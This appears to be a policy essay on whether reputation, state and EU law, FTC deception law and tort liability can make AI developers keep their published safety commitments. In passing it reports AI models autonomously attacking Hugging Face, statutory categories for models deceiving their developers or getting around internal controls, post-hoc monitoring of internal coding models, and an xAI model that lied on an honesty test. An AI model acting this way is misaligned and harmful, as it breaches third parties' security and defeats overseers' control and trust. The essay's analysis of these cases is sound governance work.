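Customers can stop buying from a developer that drops a safety commitment. *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about* (Eadicicco and Goldman, 2026) reported, in the week Anthropic removed its pause commitment, that the company had built its brand on self-imposed limits. Anthropic therefore had a lot to lose, but nine months later it was worth $2 trillion. Some customers may have left, and better models may have won others, but any loss was too small to stop the company's growth.

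Eadicicco and Goldman compare Anthropic with Apple, which refused to help investigators unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple took heavy criticism, but privacy later became part of its brand. However, Apple was protecting its own customers, whereas a pause mostly protects people who have bought nothing from the developer. Even when safety benefits customers, the developer may not be paid for the full benefit. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modeled a company that supplies AI to several competing businesses and found that it may invest too little in safety for this reason.

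Investors can sell their shares or refuse to invest more, and research on other industries suggests that they care who was harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied the share prices of firms that British financial regulators had penalized. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When it had hurt third parties, there was no such loss, and in the 2011 version of the paper the announcement had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price.

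Pollution is a closer match for the risks that AI developers impose on outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American firms lost market value after breaking environmental rules, but only by about as much as the legal penalties cost them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this result and found no significant reputational penalty in newer data either. These studies are the best evidence against relying on investors to protect third parties. However, they do not cover AI companies, and Anthropic had no public share price when it withdrew its commitment. An AI catastrophe could also destroy the developer responsible, which gives its shareholders more reason to worry than a routine pollution fine would.

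Employees have power over a developer because they can leave and skilled researchers are hard to replace. The clearest example of that power worked against caution. According to Eadicicco and Goldman, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 because it feared he was moving too fast to keep the company's promises on safety. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and the board rehired him within days. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit in February 2026. Their departures came about a week before Anthropic removed its pause commitment, so they were not a response to the removal, and they did not prevent it.

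Governments can withhold contracts and cooperation, but they do not always want more safeguards. In the week Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract and effectively blacklist the company unless it loosened its restrictions on military use. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the dispute was related to the new policy. The dispute does show that a large customer can use the threat of withdrawing business to weaken a commitment.

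Other developers can refuse to match a commitment or stop honoring their own. Anthropic had hoped its policy would push rivals to adopt similar ones, in a "race to the top". Several did publish frameworks, but Duffy and Eadicicco reported that Anthropic now suggested the race had not worked out as hoped. Rivals also share a reputation to some extent, as nuclear operators do. If the public blames every AI company for one company's accident, a careful developer loses reputation through its competitors' mistakes and gets less credit for its own care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that this can lead developers to take less care than is efficient.

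### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year to create what it calls "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey, which five answered.

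Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They were Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj, who are academic AI researchers; Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford; Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode; and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. They judged each company against an absolute standard and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

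| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

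The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and accused them of moving the goalposts. One thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". A customer who leaves one of these companies over a weakened pledge will find that its main rivals have weakened theirs too.

The panel does not represent the full range of opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the Index penalizes companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice.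 None of this casts much doubt on the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the published texts.

Anthropic still came first, with the same grade as before it withdrew its commitment. The reviewers used absolute standards, but the results are easiest to read as a ranking, and the leader in a ranking can do worse and still come first. Safety frameworks count for one sixth of the total. If the reviewers had cut Anthropic's grade in that area by a whole letter, its overall score would have fallen by about 0.17 to 2.49, still well ahead of OpenAI. If every company weakens the same promise, the order need not change. Customers choosing a supplier do need to know which is best, but a separate grade for keeping promises would make it harder for a company to offset a withdrawal with good work elsewhere.

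Lower-ranked companies have more reason to improve, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of the companies had taken part, compared with almost none at first. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and legal deadlines could also explain the better documents. The institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

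### When public pressure changed what a company did

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report, although it had promised in Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Its head of product for Gemini said the release was only experimental, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On April 9, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent breach. Google published a short report a week later, and on April 28 it added that outside testers had been involved, without naming them. It published a longer report in June.

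That August, 60 British lawmakers called the release "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025). They wanted Google to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule and to name the governments and other outsiders that tested each model. They also asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, which would have closed the "experimental" loophole. Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

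Google's next major launch went better. When it released Gemini 3 in November, it named the UK institute and three private testing companies in its announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, and it published a detailed *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month. Mowshowitz was still disappointed by how little Google disclosed about the outside tests. Google did not credit its critics, and it may have planned some of these changes anyway. But the lawmakers had specifically asked it to name testers, and public pressure is a plausible reason it started doing so.

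Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recount a clearer case from 2024. A Vox investigation found that OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from disparaging the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses after the press scrutiny. Their removal also made it easier for the public to learn about later broken promises, because former employees could speak more freely.

Anthropic has not restored its pause commitment despite criticism. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* called the company's reasoning a "spurious justification", and in July the Index urged Anthropic to reverse the change. This case probably differs from the other two in how much the developer could lose by giving in to criticism. A developer loses little by publishing a report or deleting a contract clause, so even a modest loss of trust is worse. A promise to pause could make it lose its place among the leaders,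 and bad press alone is unlikely to do that much harm.

### What reputation can reach that courts cannot

Reputation works quickly and where legal action is unavailable, which is the best reply to people who consider it too weak. Google published its first safety report within a week of Nolan and Kahn's article, long before a court could have heard a case about it. The British lawmakers who signed the letter could embarrass an American company without having legal power over it. Anthropic's critics could object at once to a withdrawal that left no broken promise for a court to enforce. Critics can also act before anyone is harmed, as when a researcher resigns over a risk.

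Reputation protects third parties only if someone with influence over the developer acts on their behalf. Safety researchers and lawmakers sometimes do, though shareholders rarely punish harm to outsiders. A developer that needs to recruit people who worry about catastrophe therefore has a good reason to protect its reputation. That reason is much weaker for a company such as xAI. The Index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and the company did not return the institute's survey this time.

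## The case for enforcing published promises by law

A company that does not depend on public approval may still obey a court. Supporters of legal enforcement argue that developers have already written down what careful conduct involves, so the law can require them to follow it without officials having to write technical rules for a technology that changes every few months. For this reason, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supports mandated transparency as a starting point.

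A promise can become legally enforceable in three ways. A statute can require a developer to publish a framework and follow it, a broken promise can count as misleading customers under the law against deceptive business practices, or a government can negotiate an agreement with a single company. These routes differ most in what happens when the developer changes its mind.

### California's SB 53

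The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

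SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models that only the company's own staff use. The developer decides almost all of what the framework says about them. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

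Other duties help officials and the public check whether the developer is complying. A large developer releasing a new model must summarize its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the steps it took to follow its framework. It must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why.

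Much of the evidence of a breach will be inside the company, so SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can report a violation to the attorney general, and the developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Engineers in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

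Enforcement is the weakest part. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The statute does not specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many. In the invented example of a developer that saves $1 billion by dropping a safeguard, a single maximum fine would equal a thousandth of the saving. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), members of the public cannot sue over noncompliance. An earlier draft, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it, would have required yearly outside audits of compliance from 2030, but the final law does not.

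*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose more favorably. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management, collects evidence about how well it works, and uses that evidence to write better policy later. On this view, a small fine is tolerable if the reports are honest and complete. But the reports do not compensate or protect anyone in the meantime.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

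New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The legislature's original bill would also have banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act leaves out this ban, which a developer could not have escaped by editing its framework.

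The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, is stricter than California's law in a few respects. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. These developers pay for the office, and the department can write regulations.

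Illinois added the audits that the other two states had dropped. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires an independent auditor to check every year whether a large developer follows its own framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York removed a similar requirement after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. An auditor can find breaches that no whistleblower reports, but cannot make a developer strengthen a weak framework.

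The European Union starts from duties set by law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them an accepted way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

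A signatory to the safety chapter must write and implement a state-of-the-art framework. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the severe risks are acceptable. The developer chooses the criteria and makes the determination, as in California, but it must defend both to the EU's AI Office. A company that breaks the Code does not automatically violate the Act, but it would then have to show that it complied with the Act in some other way.

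| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Duty to follow own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, for those that sign the safety chapter |
| After a material change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Same as California | Send the new text to the AI Office within five business days, with a record of what changed and why |
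| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, enough to affect a decision about a safeguard.

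The state laws could also lose their force. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress or a court could override one. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

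### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. Under its longstanding policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh.

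The FTC has used both powers against companies that abandoned privacy promises. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting the information out, and afterward rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC called the original rentals deceptive. It also alleged that Gateway acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. In a 2004 settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed to get customers' consent before applying such a change to information it already held.

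The FTC made a similar allegation in 2011 against Facebook, which had changed its settings in a way that made public some information users had kept private, such as their lists of friends. Facebook agreed to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings again. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that agreement. The FTC usually cannot collect a civil penalty for a first deception, so much of its power comes from enforcing the orders that follow.

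These cases are the closest American consumer law comes to a rule against withdrawing a promise. But both companies could still treat new information differently if they told customers first. The old promise continued to protect only the information people had already handed over while relying on it. People rarely give a developer anything comparable in reliance on a safety commitment. A business that signed a long contract because of a developer's pause commitment might have an argument, but a member of the public who never dealt with the developer gave it nothing. An open withdrawal that affects only future models looks much like the changes the FTC allowed.

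A breach fits the law of deception better, even when the promise mainly protects third parties. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, and so subject to the state's false advertising law. The workers were not Nike's customers, but shoppers might have cared how Nike's suppliers treated them. The parties settled before trial. By the same reasoning, a developer could deceive its customers by advertising safeguards that protect other people and then not using them.

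The remedy would still go mainly to customers. When Volkswagen sold diesel cars that cheated on emissions tests, the FTC sued over its "clean diesel" advertising, and buyers received more than $9.5 billion. People who had breathed the exhaust got no share of that money, and other agencies dealt with the pollution. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, which excludes someone who only faces a higher risk.

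Developers have two further defenses. A promise that a company sincerely meant when it made it does not become false when the company changes its mind, and most frameworks warn that they may change. But a developer that leaves a promise on its website after deciding to ignore it misleads readers about its present plans. Deception law is therefore more useful against a silent breach than against an open withdrawal like Anthropic's in February 2026.

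### The agreement between OpenAI and two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the plan in return for commitments that OpenAI set out in a memorandum of understanding. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection on similar terms.

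Under these terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a model's release. After the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that this committee was overseeing the company's review.

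An agreement like this has an advantage over a framework because the developer cannot rewrite it alone. If OpenAI weakened its Preparedness Framework to please investors, Bonta could object that the directors had considered something they had agreed to ignore. He would have trouble proving it, since boards deliberate in private and a director can nearly always connect commercial success to the mission. The memorandum also lets the committee stop a release but does not specify when it must.

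Other developers have made no such agreement. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity and the company needed their cooperation at a particular moment. Governments have no similar leverage over Google, Meta or xAI.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The argument over the release was the first public test of the law's duty to comply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why the company treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations, which cover professional-level challenges, attacks on web applications and complete operations against a simulated network.

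The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a company-wide or other large-scale internal deployment of a High model. The Midas Project alleged that these safeguards were missing for GPT-5.3-Codex. Because the requirement covers internal deployment, the alleged breach could have begun before the model's public release. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for a High model that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this intended meaning in a later version of the framework.

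According to the system card, OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but it checked the models' actions only after they had taken them. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the document in which it assesses whether its safeguards are sufficient. If the requirement applied, OpenAI had probably not met it, so the dispute is mainly about whether it applied.

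Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents' wording did not look ambiguous to him. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account from the Midas Project's side, reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. An ordinary reader would probably agree, since the list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy.

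The facts about autonomy are less clear. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, as Nolan reported. The system card also contains evidence against OpenAI's position. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This is at least close to what most people would mean by long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had not set a threshold for it.

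OpenAI's good faith would not necessarily protect it under SB 53. The law makes an exception for reasonable, good-faith statements about a developer's compliance, but not for failing to comply. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, and SB 53 contains no rule for interpreting an ambiguous one. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same with frameworks would give developers good reason to write clearly. If courts instead accepted any plausible reading the developer offered, developers could use vague wording as a defense.

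A developer can also avoid even the modest duties that come with changing a framework by calling the change a clarification. OpenAI had nothing to amend if its note about its intended meaning only explained what the framework had always meant. But if the note changed the requirement, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI would have had until about March 7 to publish a modified framework and a justification.

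No outcome had become public by late July. By then Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had made a new argument to Fortune. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seemed to meet the condition OpenAI had insisted on in February, and he asked where the safeguards were. That November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

Precise wording would make such disputes easier to settle. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher recounts that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%. An attorney general could prove a breach of xAI's rule much more easily than a breach of OpenAI's, but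 the company could still dispute whether the rule covered a particular model.

Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. It first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied to the update, then added that it had done further ones. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but lets each developer describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

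### Rewriting a promise before breaking it

These disputes all involve a promise that was still in place. Suppose instead that a developer's framework requires a safeguard before release, and the safeguard is late. The company deletes the requirement on June 1, releases the model on June 2, and publishes the new framework with a justification on July 1. SB 53 does not require it to warn anyone, wait for approval or have a good reason.

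Whether the company has broken the law depends on which text applied on June 2. The company would argue that its framework had already changed and that it had 30 days to publish the new version. The attorney general could reply that a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and that the only published version still required the safeguard. The statute does not settle the point. But a company with competent lawyers would avoid this dispute by publishing the new text on June 1, and could then almost certainly release the model the next day without breaching its duty to comply.

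Several provisions make this maneuver harder or more embarrassing. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a report describing the steps it took to follow its framework, so it cannot let readers believe that the old safeguard is in place. If it leaves the old text on its website while acting on the new one, it risks making a misleading statement. It also cannot remove any of the ten required subjects, such as mitigations, though a framework with weak mitigations might still comply.

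The most promising provision of SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer revises it. Because the developer must also comply with its framework, a company that promises board approval and 60 days' notice for every change has to follow that procedure before it can weaken any commitment, including the procedure itself. A developer could bind itself this way to make its commitments credible. However, SB 53 does not require any particular procedure, so a company that wants to stay free to change its commitments can write a very short one.

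The European Code narrows the gap further. A signatory that deletes a safeguard must still maintain a state-of-the-art framework and determine that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge that determination. New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to add requirements through regulation. Some reformers would also make developers list each change, which would reveal when a commitment was weakened but would not delay the change.

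According to Gallagher, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. She describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. If she is right, the pause commitment was not part of the compliance framework, so removing it changed nothing that Anthropic considered itself legally bound to do.

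The attorney general might dispute that arrangement. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. The ban on misleading statements also covers everything a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in voluntary documents. But neither argument would have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pause commitment, because it published the new policy with its reasons, and SB 53 requires nothing more when a developer makes a material change.

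The privacy cases suggest a stronger rule. Gateway could not apply its new policy to information it had collected under the old one. By analogy, a law could let a developer weaken its framework only for models that it starts training after it publishes the change. A company that had finished a model but was late with a promised safeguard would then gain nothing by rewriting the promise. A regulator would need the power to grant exceptions, because a developer might otherwise be stuck with a safeguard that had turned out to be useless. None of the laws described here contains such a rule.

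### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed an earlier California AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and backed SB 53 only after he signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The immediate reason was the Hugging Face attack, which had not triggered the law's reporting rules. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI system can therefore break into another company without its developer having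 to tell the state.

OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked the state to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to prevent models from getting around internal controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's post as calling SB 53 an "important foundation".

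Some people suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new duties could raise costs for smaller rivals and protect OpenAI's lead, though he added that the protections might still be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The objection would be weaker if California applied the new duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as it does with most of SB 53.

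The proposal came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it might be too late to pass. In November, Ziosi still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to achieve. A statutory duty to monitor models would be an important change because a developer could not remove it by editing its own framework. But OpenAI did not ask for a limit on rewriting frameworks, and it was rewriting its own that month.

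## The case for liability and insurance

A developer can change its own safety framework but not the law on who pays for an accident. Supporters of liability therefore focus more on making developers pay for harm than on holding them to their promises. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would keep any safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented, whether or not it had promised to. It could drop the others, and no official would have to work out which safeguards were worth their cost.

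Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, takes this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He favors tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, because it directly addresses the core problem with frontier AI. He was responding to Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), who had argued on the legal website Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over.

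### Negligence and strict liability

A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone is hurt as a result. As the Lawfare article points out, it owes this care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have no contract with it. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI systems, explains that courts weigh how likely and severe the harm was against the burden of preventing it. In the invented example of the $2 billion release, a $1 billion safeguard removes $4.5 billion of expected harm. A court that knew those figures would probably find it unreasonable to omit the safeguard.

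Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American courts already apply strict liability to activities like these, which are uncommon and dangerous even when done carefully. The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution. In the example, the safeguard leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster, or $0.5 billion of expected harm. A careful developer would be liable for all of that harm under strict liability but none of it under negligence.

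According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Some courts have treated software as a product, which would add product liability, a partly stricter set of rules. But product liability applies only to what a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover harm from a stolen model or from a model that only the developer's staff are using.

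Weil sees a gap in negligence law. If nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behavior, a court cannot point to a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This answer is good in principle, but a judge may hesitate to say that a company should never have released a model that millions of people find useful.

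Ramakrishnan also fears that strict liability would keep valuable models off the market, because a developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. For instance, a model that finds software flaws helps attackers but may help defenders more.

### Whether a safety commitment creates a duty

Under the American doctrine of voluntary undertaking, people who take on a protective task can be liable for doing it carelessly. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, covers someone who undertakes a service for another that they should recognize as necessary to protect a third party. If they fail to take reasonable care, they are liable for the resulting physical harm to the third party when their failure increased the risk, when they had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third party, or when the harm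 happened because someone relied on them.

*Indian Towing v. United States* (1955) applied a similar principle to a lighthouse. The Coast Guard did not have to operate a light on the island, but it did, and a barge ran aground after the light went out. The Supreme Court held that once the Coast Guard had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep it working or warn them that it was out.

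Safety commitments do not fit the doctrine well. To decide whether a failure increased the risk, courts usually compare the victim's position with what it would have been if the defendant had never taken on the task. Dropping a safeguard that was never in place leaves the public no worse off by that measure. A developer that agreed to watch for dangerous errors on a hospital's behalf might take over the hospital's duty, but a general promise to the world is not that kind of agreement. A power company might postpone its own defenses in reliance on a developer's promise to block attacks on the grid, but most members of the public have never read a safety framework. Courts also disagree about whether a promise counts if the defendant never started to carry it out.

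Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment would therefore give a plaintiff a poor case. The company had never paused under the commitment, and it announced the change openly, just as the Coast Guard could have warned sailors about the light. A developer that quietly switched off a working filter would have a much weaker defense, at least if this caused injury or property damage.

Third parties may not need this doctrine. Courts developed it largely for people, such as rescuers and inspectors, who had not created the danger. A developer creates the danger it promises to control, so it already owes ordinary reasonable care.

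### The abandoned safeguard as evidence

A dropped commitment is more useful to a plaintiff as evidence of what reasonable care required. Courts generally let a jury consider a company's own safety rules but do not treat them as the legal standard, partly because companies would otherwise write weaker ones. An old commitment can show that the developer knew about the danger, and past use of the safeguard shows that it was practical. A federal rule of evidence generally stops plaintiffs from proving negligence with improvements a company made after an accident, but it does not protect a company that removed a safeguard before one.

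The developer might answer that its rivals did not use the safeguard either. That would help but not settle the matter, because an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although most tugs had none. The developer would do better to show that the safeguard had not worked or that it had adopted a better one. A candid explanation published at the time of the change would be good evidence of this.

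Plaintiffs already cite departures from planned safety work in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model before Google. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly.

Under a liability system, detailed promises and careful records give future plaintiffs more evidence. A test that reveals a danger can help a victim prove what caused an injury and show that the developer knew about the risk. Ramakrishnan warns that this gives a self-interested developer a reason to investigate less. Strict liability would not remove the problem, since proof of serious fault would still increase the damages. He concludes that government officials or neutral experts need to check that developers are studying the risks of their models, because liability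 alone may discourage this research.

Courts also decide these cases late and with little expertise. Fathom gives the hypothetical example of a juror who must judge which tests and safeguards were reasonable ten years earlier, when the field was new. A company's published safety framework would help that juror because it records what the company's experts thought necessary at the time.

### Proving that the safeguard would have helped

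A victim has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, as well as that its model was involved. If a developer skips a promised round of testing and the model later gives someone dangerous advice, the victim must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it or hold the model back. Weil considers this a serious obstacle because nobody can trace the cause inside the model, and he offers it as another reason for strict liability.

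Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the burden of proof when it would defeat the claims of a whole group of deserving victims, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos. In a 1998 case about a drug overdose, a federal appeals court held that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. This reasoning would suit cases where a developer drops a specific safety commitment. If a developer had written that it needed a filter to stop a model from helping people make a pathogen, and then removed the filter, a victim of an attack with such a pathogen could cite the developer's own account of the danger.

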